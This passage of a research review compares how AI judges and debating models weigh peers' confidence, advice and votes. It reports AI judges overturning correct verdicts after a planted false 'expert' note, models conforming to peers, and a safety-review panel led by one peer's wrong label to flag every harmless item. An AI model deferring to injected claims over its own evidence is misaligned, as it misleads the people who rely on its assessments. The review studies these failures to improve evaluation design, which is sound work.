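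Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was said to be more accurate, as it should, but it switched too easily. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way question provides no information, yet Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, it usually switched when its confidence was below 92% and 96%, respectively, instead of only below 60% and 70%. Opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as much.

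Those figures come from trials in which Gemma could not see its own first answer. When it could, it switched after opposing advice 39% of the time instead of 85%. So the result of an exchange between judges may depend on whether the prompt shows each judge its own earlier assessment alongside the other judges'.

Smaller models may hardly use information about reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two models with about two billion parameters four-option questions and a prediction from a source with a stated accuracy. A source with 25% accuracy is guessing and should have no influence, yet the share of answers matching its prediction rose from 49% to 85% for Qwen 3.5 2B and to 72% for Gemma 4 E2B. With a stated accuracy of 0%, which rules out the predicted option, the shares were still 79% and 73%. The models also moved strongly towards an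 answer when the prompt credited it to the user's dog. But they moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they used a direct statement much better than a reliability figure.

In one respect, these small models followed Bayes' rule. A hint added roughly the same amount to an option's log-odds whether the model had previously thought it likely or unlikely, so the models kept their own evidence but gave the hint too much weight. By contrast, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models kept only 20% to 65% of the weight of their prior beliefs when they saw new evidence. A model that starts at 90% and keeps half of its log-odds drops to 75% before adding the new evidence. The two studies used different measures of belief, which may explain the conflict. Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the models had reasoned, while the other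 study measured the probabilities of possible answers directly.

A model can reach an accurate final probability without weighing opinions well. *BASIL* (2025) found that some models react too strongly to evidence and others too weakly. Deferring to a user's opinion made the overreacting models less accurate, but it could move the underreacting ones closer to the right probability without improving their reasoning.

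### Confident wording and authority

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could check evidence by running code, opening files and querying databases. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. Each judge assessed each case three times with the note and three times without it, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

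In one case, the agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the expert and failed the agent. This kind of mistake, in which the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it, accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful changes in the two Claude judges.

Brown and colleagues also varied how certain the note sounded and counted how many additional types of error Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported in an agent's work. The effect grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". It was largest when the note came from a domain expert and smallest, though still substantial, when it came from an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length, so Sonnet was responding to the claim and its certainty, not just to the presence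 of a note.

Sharing graded confidence is useful only if the judge receiving it responds to certainty in this way. But the certainty in this experiment was arbitrary, so responding to it could only mislead the judge. Real AI judges could cause the same problem if, like the relevance judges described earlier, they are nearly as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

Labels of expertise raise a similar difficulty. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found that models answering hard science questions switched to a peer's answer 72% of the time when the prompt described the peer as an expert in the field, and 46% when it described the peer as an expert in another field. Preferring the relevant expert makes sense, but the peer gave the same answer in both cases. When Guerra and colleagues gave one of the six people a title such as "team leader", the rate of false endorsement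 after wrong opinions rose from 25.5% to 39.7%.

Newer judges seem to resist some of these cues. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 became much less accurate when the prompt falsely said that most people preferred the wrong answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran a similar test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, with claims that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They counted a judge as biased if it had at least five wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. None of the five language-model judges from 2026 met that standard, but five of eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, did. Good calibration did not prevent this bias.

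Resisting a claimed majority helps a judge when the claim is false, but if the judge also ignores other judges' real opinions, it can't gain anything from sharing opinions with them. The claimed majority in Lukassen and colleagues' test always favoured the worse answer, so the test can't distinguish a judge that weighs opinions well from one that ignores them.

### Telling updating from anchoring

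To separate justified updating from anchoring, an experimenter first needs to record each judge's private assessment. Some judges then see another judge's real assessments, with right and wrong ones in their natural proportions, while others see random assessments with the same wording and layout. A judge that updates sensibly should become more accurate after seeing the real assessments, even though they will sometimes mislead it. An anchored judge will also move towards the random ones, even when it has been told that they are random.

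Some judges should answer again without seeing anything new, as a control, because models often change their answers anyway. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) includes this control in an experiment on exchanging probabilities, where some models see a peer's estimate and others see only a request to reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) classed 1,923 cases as reconsideration, compared with only 960 in which a model kept its answer when it reflected alone but adopted a peer's position that came without reasons. The models' average stated confidence beforehand was about 96% to 97% in both groups, so knowing it would have helped little in predicting which ones would follow a peer.

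The experimenter should also vary the colleague's accuracy, tell the judges what it is, and compare how far they change their opinions with the change Bayes' rule implies. To test graded confidence, the experimenter would show some judges the colleague's verdict and others the probability behind it. Among experiments with judges, the one by Brown and colleagues came closest to this. They varied how certain the note sounded, but that certainty was unrelated to accuracy.

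In practice, a judge would have to learn how reliable the other judges are. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a system that estimates each adviser's reliability from that adviser's verified answers to similar questions, and sets it at one half until any are available. But an evaluator could also use such a record to weight the judges' private assessments.

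## Experiments in which AI models share confidence while answering questions

In the closest available tests, models share confidence while answering questions rather than while grading answers. Researchers compare debates in which models see one another's answers, reasons and confidence with debates in which they see only the answers and reasons. An answer without a confidence score resembles a judge's pass-fail verdict, so this is close to comparing shared verdicts with shared probabilities.

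The results may not carry over to grading, partly because agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are more possible wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, independently. On questions with ten options, they are right 98% of the time when they agree, assuming their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine options. Two equally accurate judges giving pass-fail verdicts are right 84% of the time when they agree. A solution to a maths problem is also easier to check than a complaint that a summary leaves out something important, so a lone model with the right answer has a better chance of persuading the others on a maths problem.

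ReConcile and DebUnc, both from 2024, are early systems in which models share their confidence. ReConcile prompts each model for its confidence and rescales it by a fixed rule. DebUnc either writes each model's uncertainty into the prompt or uses it to adjust the other models' attention to that model's words. It then takes a plain majority vote. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) compares several ways of measuring and calibrating the confidence that models share.

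### Debates between two models

Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each model first answered alone, and the two then debated for two rounds, with GPT-4o-mini speaking first. The questions came from the benchmarks BIGGSM (long arithmetic problems), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MATH (competition mathematics). Lin and Hooi either asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100 or computed one from the probabilities of the words in the final answer.

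The table shows results for the computed confidence after Platt scaling, which the researchers fitted on separate questions with known answers. The last column shows how much sharing confidence raised the average accuracy of the two models' own final answers.

| Partner and benchmark | Better model alone | Pair without confidence | Pair with confidence | Rise in the models' own accuracy (points) |
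|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 4.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| Llama, MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 74.7% | 7.2 |
| Phi, BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 3.2 |
| Phi, MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.5% | 2.5 |
| Phi, MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 2.0 |

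Debate with confidence beat plain debate in all eight comparisons, but it didn't always beat the better model alone by much. On MMLU, sharing confidence raised the score of debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama from 78.3% to 83.3%, but Llama alone scored 82.0%. On BIGGSM, Phi alone did better than any of the debates.

### How the researchers broke ties

When two models disagree, neither answer has a majority. Lin and Hooi broke these ties at random in debates without confidence scores, but took the more confident model's answer when scores were available. The pair could therefore have scored higher with confidence scores even if both models had ignored the scores they saw.

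Using confidence only to choose between final answers can improve results a great deal, as Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) inadvertently showed in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*. They had 30 pairings of open models debate for one round without seeing each other's confidence. They then scored the same final answers in two ways, settling disagreements either by coin toss or by following the more confident model. Following the more confident model scored about 15 points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, 3 to 6 points higher on detecting a writer's stance, about 2 points higher on MMLU and about 1 point higher on detecting hate speech. Because the debates were identical, all of these gains came from answer selection.

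Lin and Hooi also reported each model's final accuracy separately, so readers can check how much tie-breaking affected the results. Random tie-breaking should give a pair the average accuracy of its two members. On MMLU with Llama, that average rose from 78.3% to 82.4% when the models shared confidence, so about four points of the pair's five-point gain came from better final answers and about one from choosing between them. Across all eight comparisons, the models' own accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points and the pair's score by 3.3.

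The tie-breaking rule explains little of the gain here, probably because the models usually agreed by the end. With three models, where a majority is more common, debate in which the models shared their confidence still improved accuracy, but by less.

### What the exchange added

An evaluator could also have followed the more confident model without a debate. Lin and Hooi don't report this baseline, but their counts allow a rough estimate. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini and Llama averaged 79.2% when they worked alone. On 369 of the 2,000 questions, one model was right, the other was wrong, and their confidence differed. The right model was more confident on 230 of these, about 45 more than expected by chance. Following the more confident model would therefore add 2.3 points, bringing accuracy to about 81.4%, compared with 83.3% after the debate.

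By the same calculation, choosing the more confident first answer would have scored about 81% with Phi on MMLU, compared with 83.5% after debate. On BIGGSM, it would have scored about 70% with Llama and 78% with Phi, but the debates scored 63.2% and 74.7%. The models seem to have persuaded each other to abandon correct answers to arithmetic problems. These estimates assume that the models were as accurate in the first round as they were alone, but they suggest that debate is sometimes less accurate than choosing the more confident first answer, even when confidence is calibrated.

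Sharing confidence may have helped mainly by protecting the stronger model, Llama, which seems to have switched from right answers too easily without confidence scores. On MMLU, Llama scored 82.0% when answering alone, 76.7% after plain debate and 83.4% after debate with confidence scores. Its weaker partner, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3%, 79.8% and 81.4% under the same three conditions.

Calibrated scores also show which model is better on the benchmark as a whole. Suppose both models always claim 90% confidence, and calibration changes this to 82% for Llama and 76% for GPT-4o-mini. The models can use these scores to decide which of them to trust more, even though the scores are the same for every question. An evaluator with the labelled questions needed for calibration could instead use those questions to pick Llama and skip the debate, scoring 1.3 points lower on MMLU than the debate does.

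The prompts also differed, since only the debates with confidence included an instruction to pay special attention to the scores and to examine an answer further if its score was low. This instruction could have improved the answers by making the models check more carefully. Giving models the same instruction with randomly shuffled scores would show how much the scores themselves contribute.

One of Lin and Hooi's sample debates shows how hard it is to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of argument. Asked which crops people grew at Yangshao sites in ancient China, GPT-4o-mini chose beans, millet and maize, with a confidence of 71. Llama chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a confidence of 85, and pointed out that maize came from the Americas. GPT-4o-mini switched, citing both the confidence scores and the point about maize, which would have been a good reason to switch at any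 level of confidence. In the next round it praised Llama's "high confidence score of 92", although Llama's scores had been 85 and 84.

### Whether calibration makes shared confidence more useful

Calibration can change which of two models appears more confident. Besides Platt scaling and temperature scaling, Lin and Hooi tested histogram binning, which sorts the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of answers in its range that were right. The table shows the average improvement in percentage points over plain debate across the eight comparisons.

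| Source of confidence | No calibration | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Stated by the model | 2.4 | 3.6 | Not applicable | 1.4 |

Platt scaling beat raw confidence in 12 of 16 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. It helped most on BIGGSM, where stated confidence had a calibration error of 57 points for GPT-4o-mini and 69 for Llama. Platt scaling cut these errors to 2 and 4 points on the questions used to fit it, and raised the pair's accuracy from 60.8% to 65.5%. On MATH, the same pair did slightly better with raw stated confidence. Histogram binning made stated confidence less useful on average.

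Calibration plausibly helped GPT-4o-mini and Phi in debates on MMLU by making the correct model more likely to be the more confident one. After one round with raw word probabilities, the correct model was more confident in only 27 of the 99 cases where the two disagreed and their confidence differed. After Platt scaling, it was more confident in 100 of 174 such cases. The pair's final accuracy was 80.1% with raw confidence and 83.5% with calibrated confidence.

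The results on MATH are harder to explain. When the models first disagreed and their stated confidence differed, the right model was more confident only 42% of the time, with either partner. Those debates still beat plain debate by about 3 to 4 points. Lin and Hooi point to the many cases where both models stated the same confidence. But the scores favoured the wrong model more often, so the gain probably came from something else, such as the instruction to examine doubtful answers.

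Calibration seems to help most when raw confidence is badly wrong, but it requires labelled questions from the same benchmark. Lin and Hooi did not test whether a correction fitted on one benchmark works on another.

A coarser confidence scale made little difference to accuracy on most benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini and Phi, rounding confidence to a scale from 0 to 10 changed accuracy by at most 1 point on MMLU and MATH, whether the confidence came from word probabilities or from the models' own statements. The largest changes were drops of 3.4 points on BIGGSM and 2.5 on BIG-Bench Hard.

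### Training models to share confidence

Instead of correcting the scores afterwards, Zhu and colleagues trained models to state better ones. Their debates used five copies of Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. Apart from scaling factors, the training reward for confidence was

z log c + (1 − z) log(1 − c)

where c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model does best by being honest about its chances. If it is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is −0.67 when it states 0.6 and −0.98 when it states 0.9.

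This training raised the AUROC of stated confidence on hard questions from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Estimating confidence from how often repeated answers agreed gave a higher AUROC, about 0.85 for both models.

The researchers then trained the models to use confidence in debate, rewarding both correct answers and calibration. Some models learned to skip the discussion and write only a final answer. To prevent this, they added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". The added reward encourages a model to mention the other models, but not necessarily to weigh their confidence.

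Some versions of the method also started with more varied answers, sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most from one another. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks, counting MMLU once.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied start, no training | 74.9% | 69.5% |
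| Varied start, training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Training with the confidence reward | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, training with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Zhu and colleagues' claim of consistent gains holds for their full method (last row), which beat plain debate and majority voting for each model on all six benchmarks and on two MMLU subjects that the paper lists separately. The average gain over a majority vote was less than 2.5 points, which is modest given the training required. The varied start also needed twice as many first answers as the vote.

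In 5 of 16 comparisons, their results contradict their claim that training with the confidence reward, even without a varied start, beat training without it on every dataset. For example, Llama scored 89.1% on school maths problems without the reward and 88.2% with it.

However, in that comparison, only the models trained without the confidence reward had a varied start. When both groups of models had a varied start, the confidence reward helped in 15 of 16 comparisons, and in the exception the difference was 0.1 points. The average gain across the six benchmarks was 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. This is better evidence that learning to express confidence improves debate, though the gain is small.

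The comparison still doesn't show that sharing the scores caused the improvement. Learning to judge its own answers could make a model reason more carefully, or keep it from abandoning a correct answer, even if it never saw another model's score. The comparison also doesn't include debates in which untrained models share confidence, or a vote among the trained models before they debate. Without these, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the exchange.

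### Combining confidence after a debate

In debates between two models, Elahi and colleagues had the models share their reasons while an evaluator collected their confidence separately. Their method accepts a model's revised answer only if the debate raised its confidence by more than a set amount, and otherwise keeps the original. If the two resulting answers agree, the method adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it picks the more confident one and subtracts the other's log-odds.

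If two models each give the same answer 80% confidence, each has odds of 4 to 1, and adding their log-odds gives combined odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. This assumes that their evidence is independent, which is unlikely after they have read each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the total log-odds by a factor fitted on labelled data. The typical factor was 0.65, which reduces the 94% to 86%. In 118 of 120 settings, the factor was below 1. Applying it cut the main method's calibration error almost in half.

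The combined confidence was better at separating right from wrong answers. The researchers discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. On this measure, the main method beat debate limited to initial disagreements by a median of just over 2 points. But on three of the five benchmarks, its answers were hardly more accurate than the better model's alone. Plain debate was still the most accurate method on MMLU when confidence came from word probabilities.

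It is unclear whether the debate itself contributed much. Elahi and colleagues describe combining the original answers without debate as substantially less effective, but in their comparison, debate had a median advantage of only 0.08 points with word probabilities, which was not significant, and 0.45 points with stated confidence. If those figures are right, an evaluator who wants to know which answers to trust can get most of the benefit by combining the original answers.

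### Stronger models making forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much stronger than the models in the experiments above. Groups of three forecast the answers to 202 yes-or-no questions about future events. Each model gave a probability, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and then gave a new probability. The researchers used the group's median.

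Accuracy was measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened. When three different models had the same background information, exchange reduced the average loss from 0.501 to 0.481, which is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The result was significant on its own (p = 0.017), but not after a standard correction for the four tests performed, which requires p to be below 0.0125. When each model had different information, the improvement was about as large but less certain (p = 0.18).

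Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve, and their average loss rose slightly. These groups also answered twice, so answering twice probably doesn't fully explain the improvement in the mixed groups. Different models may catch mistakes that copies of one model share.

All of these groups exchanged probabilities, so the experiment compares exchange with pooling. It does not test whether the models would have done worse if they had shared only yes-or-no forecasts.

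### Whether uncalibrated confidence helps

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) is the cleanest test of raw confidence because it changed whether models could see one another's confidence scores and kept the final voting rule the same. The main team, GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, solved logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. The models discussed one character at a time and voted on all the roles at the end.

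Making confidence visible raised the share of correct roles by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant. With a standard error of 1.7 points, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 6. Wu and colleagues conclude that visible confidence offers limited gains, but their results don't rule out an effect as large as Lin and Hooi's.

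In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit with smaller models. They compared plain debate with debate that included uncalibrated uncertainty scores, using four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged over six tasks rose in six of eight comparisons and fell in the two with the smallest model. The average gain was about 0.4 points.

One of these tasks is closer to grading because it uses labels from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. Adding uncertainty scores reduced accuracy on this task in five of eight comparisons, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points across all eight. The results varied a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it gives no reason to expect a larger benefit for judges.

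Raw confidence can also be nearly useless on tasks that resemble grading. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of the same model debated whether sources supported particular claims. Their confidence after the debate correlated only 0.10 with being right, but 0.69 with their confidence before it. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 63% of the time, compared with about 58% for those at 0.9 or above, so giving the most confident answers more weight would have favoured a less accurate group. Misplaced confidence could also lead models to agree too soon. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found premature agreement in 71% of debates that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 20% of those that ended with a right one.

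Lin and Hooi's results are the best evidence for sharing raw (uncalibrated) confidence. It improved on plain debate in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of about 2 points. But this gain includes the effects of the different tie-breaking rule and the instruction to examine doubtful answers. Lin and Hooi also give the models' separate accuracy only for calibrated confidence.

Sharing confidence without training or calibration therefore probably helps a little in some debates, but no experiment here shows that the scores themselves caused a gain. The evidence for calibrated confidence is stronger, especially when the models differ in ability and the evaluator has access to labelled questions from the same task. In nearly all of these debates, the models also read one another's reasons, which may already have revealed much of their doubt. Scores could help more when judges share only a verdict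 and a number.

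## Experiments in which panels of AI judges deliberate or vote

When AI judges disagree about an output, an evaluator can count their votes or let them discuss it. PoLL (Verga et al., 2024) takes the first approach, combining assessments that several different models make without seeing one another's. ChatEval (Chan et al., 2023) takes the second, having judges with assigned roles discuss the output. Yu reports that ChatEval's ratings correlated with human ratings about 10% to 16% better than a single judge's, and that the benefit shrank when every judge had the same role.

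In December 2025, Feng and colleagues tested panels modelled on PoLL and debates modelled on ChatEval. They showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. In the hard pairs, both answers came from the same model, so they were close in quality. The table shows the share of inconsistent verdicts, so lower is better. In the panel comparisons, the single judge is the panel's most consistent member.

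| System | Easy pairs, single judge | Easy pairs, panel or debate | Hard pairs, single judge | Hard pairs, panel or debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three strong models | 7.2% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Vote among three weaker models | 13.3% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |
| Debate, Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Debate, Qwen3-30B | 18.0% | 26.1% | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Voting made verdicts slightly more consistent, while debate made them much less consistent in three of four comparisons. The exception, Qwen3-30B on hard pairs, may be due to a poor baseline. In the paper's main results, the same model judging alone was inconsistent on 41% of hard pairs, compared with 52% after debate.

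These results favour voting, but the voting panels combined three different models while the debates used copies of one, so the two setups differed in more than whether the judges interacted. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent even when that answer was worse.

Voting doesn't always help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges never beat the most accurate single judge in the main comparison, and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. That comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to pick that judge. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best could still prefer the panel.

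A vote can also override the one judge that detected a problem. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges could answer that the evidence about a claim conflicted. The paper examined 27 cases in which a panel of three wrongly picked a side. All three judges had picked that side in 14 cases, but in the other 13 the third judge had declined to pick a side and was outvoted.

### Two advocates and a panel of judges

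Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared voting and deliberation on the same task. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false. In a pair about American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research and then gave up because such flights were not viable.

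Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 acted as advocates, one for each statement, and each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Each judge chose a statement and rated its confidence in that choice from 0 to 100, read the advocates' arguments, and answered again. The judges then voted or deliberated.

Without assigned beliefs, AI judges usually chose the right statement before reading any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 85% of the time. To create disagreement, the researchers told each judge to hold a general belief that was either true or false. In the supersonic example, the true belief was that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, and the false belief was that they have not.

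Panels had three or seven judges, and the majority always had one more member than the minority. Each question went to two panels, one in which most judges were assigned a true belief and one in which most were assigned a false belief. If every judge followed its assigned belief, half of the panels would be right. Accuracy near 50% is therefore a result of the design and is weak evidence of how good the judges are.

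The same-model panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels used five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each judge in them also had an invented demographic profile.

### Voting and deliberation in same-model panels

The researchers compared four ways for a panel of three judges to reach its final answers. Two were votes, a plain one that counted each judge equally and a weighted one that gave more confident judges more weight. The other two were forms of deliberation, in which the judges shared their main points, replied to one another and then answered again, either individually or with an instruction to agree.

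| Method | Final accuracy | With a true-belief majority | With a false-belief majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 55.3% | 95.5% | 15.2% |
| Plain vote | 53.8% | 95.5% | 12.1% |
| Deliberation without consensus | 50.0% | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| Deliberation with forced consensus | 44.0% | 81.9% | 8.1% |

After correction for multiple tests, forced consensus was significantly less accurate than each of the other methods, and the weighted vote was significantly more accurate than deliberation without consensus (p = 0.019). The plain vote did not differ significantly from the weighted vote or from deliberation without consensus.

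About half of the voting panels' final 9.8-point lead existed before any judge deliberated. After reading the advocates' arguments, the voting panels had a correct majority 53.8% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the panels that were about to seek consensus. Both groups had read the same kind of debate, so the early gap may be due to slight differences in the prompts or to chance.

Deliberation with forced consensus then significantly reduced accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). But Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if its judges failed to agree. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, while 24 went from a correct majority to a wrong result. Up to two thirds of those reversals could therefore be failures to agree, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that many panels agreed on a wrong answer.

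Deliberation without consensus barely changed accuracy, which went from 50.5% to 50.0%. The researchers scored each judge's answer separately for this method but scored the panel's decision for the others, so its accuracy depends less on which side had the majority. When the majority held the true belief, for example, a third of the judges still held the false one.

### What confidence added to the vote

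The plain and confidence-weighted votes used the same judges and answers, so any difference in accuracy comes from the weighting. In panels of three, weighting produced only six more correct decisions out of 396, because one judge can rarely outweigh two confident ones.

Weighting votes by confidence has more influence in panels of seven, where three judges can outvote the other four if they are only slightly more confident. Weighting raised accuracy in these panels from 56.3% to 62.1%. It added 44 correct decisions in panels where most judges held a false belief and removed 21 in panels where most held a true one.

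That gain depends on how often the majority is wrong. Weighting raised accuracy by 22.2 percentage points when the majority held the false belief and lowered it by 10.6 points when the majority held the true one. If the same effects held elsewhere, weighting would reduce overall accuracy wherever more than about 68% of panels started with a correct majority, and many ordinary panels start out right more often than that.

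A fixed preference for certain judges can also limit how much confidence affects the verdict. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes a working committee of three judges with priorities of 6, 3 and 2. The committee multiplies each judge's priority by its stated confidence and adds up the products for each verdict. If the top judge is more than about 83% confident, its product exceeds 5, the most the other two can reach together. Many AI judges routinely state more confidence than that, so the top judge may decide nearly every case.

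Evaluators can instead weight judges by estimated reliability. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement within a panel. In simulations with six judges of unequal quality, weighting by these estimates raised accuracy from 60% to 73% in one set-up and from 52% to 61% in another. The simulated judges erred independently, which makes their reliability easier to estimate than that of real judges.

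### Agreement without accuracy

Carro and colleagues found that judges can agree more closely without becoming more accurate. The table covers panels of three judges, all running on the same model, that deliberated without having to reach consensus.

| Stage | Judges with the true belief | Judges with the false belief | Gap | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advocates' arguments | 91.2% right | 10.9% right | 80 points | 51.1% right |
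| After the arguments | 97.1% | 3.9% | 93 points | 50.5% |
| After deliberation | 84.7% | 15.3% | 69 points | 50.0% |

Reading the advocates' arguments made each judge more likely to answer in line with its assigned belief, which widened the gap between the two groups. Deliberation narrowed the gap, but the judges who had been right lost about as much accuracy as the others gained. In DeGroot's terms, the accurate judges gave their own opinions no more weight than the inaccurate judges gave theirs, so average accuracy stayed about the same.

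A study that measured only disagreement would have counted this deliberation as a success. Among people judging news, the partisan gap narrowed and accuracy improved, but the narrowing alone could not have shown the improvement in accuracy. An evaluator needs to check a panel's answers against known correct ones before treating its agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Carro and colleagues attribute the convergence to conformity. In panels of three judges using the same model, those in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

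Those rates alone don't prove conformity. As in the human groups, judges in the minority saw more disagreement, so a judge that weighed arguments purely on their merits would also switch more often when outnumbered. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could vary the number of opposing judges while keeping the arguments fixed.

Judges in the minority who changed their answers had been less confident on average than those who did not (77.8 against 80.8 on the confidence scale). This pattern could make sharing confidence useful, but it did not protect correct answers. Minority judges with the true belief were more confident than those with the false belief (81.5 against 78.7), yet they switched more often (29.3% against 21.1%).

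The researchers suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive in same-model panels. But that difference was not significant after correction, and they acknowledge that judges may simply have committed more strongly to the false belief. The prompt told judges to answer from the perspective of their assigned belief and to revise it only for sufficiently strong reasons, so a judge that kept its belief may have been following instructions.

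*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a peer's message can mislead a whole panel. Six open-weight models reviewed items from safety datasets, first alone and then after a peer sent them the wrong label. In a control condition, the peer was silent. The wrong label raised the average reviewer's false-alarm rate from 56.5% to 87.5%. It also led the panel to flag every harmless item, compared with 43.0% when the peer was silent.

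Voting made false alarms more common. If six reviewers each raise a false alarm on 87.5% of harmless items, at least four of them will do so on about 97% of those items, even if they err independently. Collecting the votes privately would not have helped in this experiment, because every reviewer had already seen the same message.

### When deliberation helped

Deliberation raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' mixed-model panels of seven, from 58.3% after the advocates' arguments to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In same-model panels of seven, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not significant. The two changes differed by 8.9 percentage points, which was highly significant. Mixed-model panels of three also improved, from 59.5% to 63.1%, but that gain was not significant after correction.

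In the mixed panels, minority judges who were wrong switched more readily than those who were right. With seven judges, those who were wrong adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those who were right abandoned it 11.1% of the time. In the same-model panels of seven, minority judges who were wrong switched 8.6% of the time, and those who were right switched 16.5% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of panel was significant with seven judges but not with three.

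Different models might catch one another's mistakes more easily, as Schneider and Schramm's forecasting results also suggested. But these judges also had different demographic profiles, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Accuracy in the mixed panels had fallen by 3 points after the advocates' arguments, so after deliberation it was only 3 points higher than at the start.

The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether the judges needed to deliberate. Before deliberation, judges with the true belief were right about 93% of the time on average, and judges with the false belief about 24%. Based on these published averages, a plain vote at that point would have been right roughly 72% of the time if the judges erred independently. The same calculation gives 53% for same-model panels of seven, close to the 56% the researchers measured in their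 voting panels.

The real figure for a mixed vote would probably be lower than 72%, since judges tend to get the same questions wrong. The 72% is also for whole panels, while the 64.3% is for individual judges. Still, a vote without deliberation might have done as well.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, found some benefit even when all the judges were copies of one model. Each of seven copies gave a judgment, then read the debate so far and answered again, for up to ten rounds. The debate ended early if all seven agreed, and otherwise the majority decided.

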